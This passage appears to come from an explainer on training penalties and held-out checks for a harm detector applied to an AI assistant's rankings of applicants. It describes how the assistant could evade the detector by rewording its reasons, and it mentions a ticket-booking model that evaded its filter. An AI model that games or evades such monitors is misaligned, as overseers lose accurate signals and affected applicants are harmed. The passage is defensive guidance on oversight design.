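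Developers can also use the findings in training. They could train a model on reviewers' decisions about individual rankings so that it recognises the same mistakes in new ones, then use its score to penalise harmful replies. The penalty has to outweigh whatever makes the harmful reply more pleasing to the agent. In the earlier example, a small weight on harm changed almost nothing.

The assistant may also learn to evade the detector, much as the ticket-booking model evaded its filter. It might replace "income not verified" with "less established finances", with the same result for the decorator. The developer should keep a separate random check whose results are never used in training, and use it to judge each new version.

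The separate check has to cover enough files to detect an improvement. If reviewers examined 250 self-employed applicants' files for each version and the errors fell from 20 to 10, the drop could still just about be due to chance. With 500 files for each version and a fall from 40 to 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A developer that releases a new version every month would need about 80 hours of reading per release to check for this one kind of harm.
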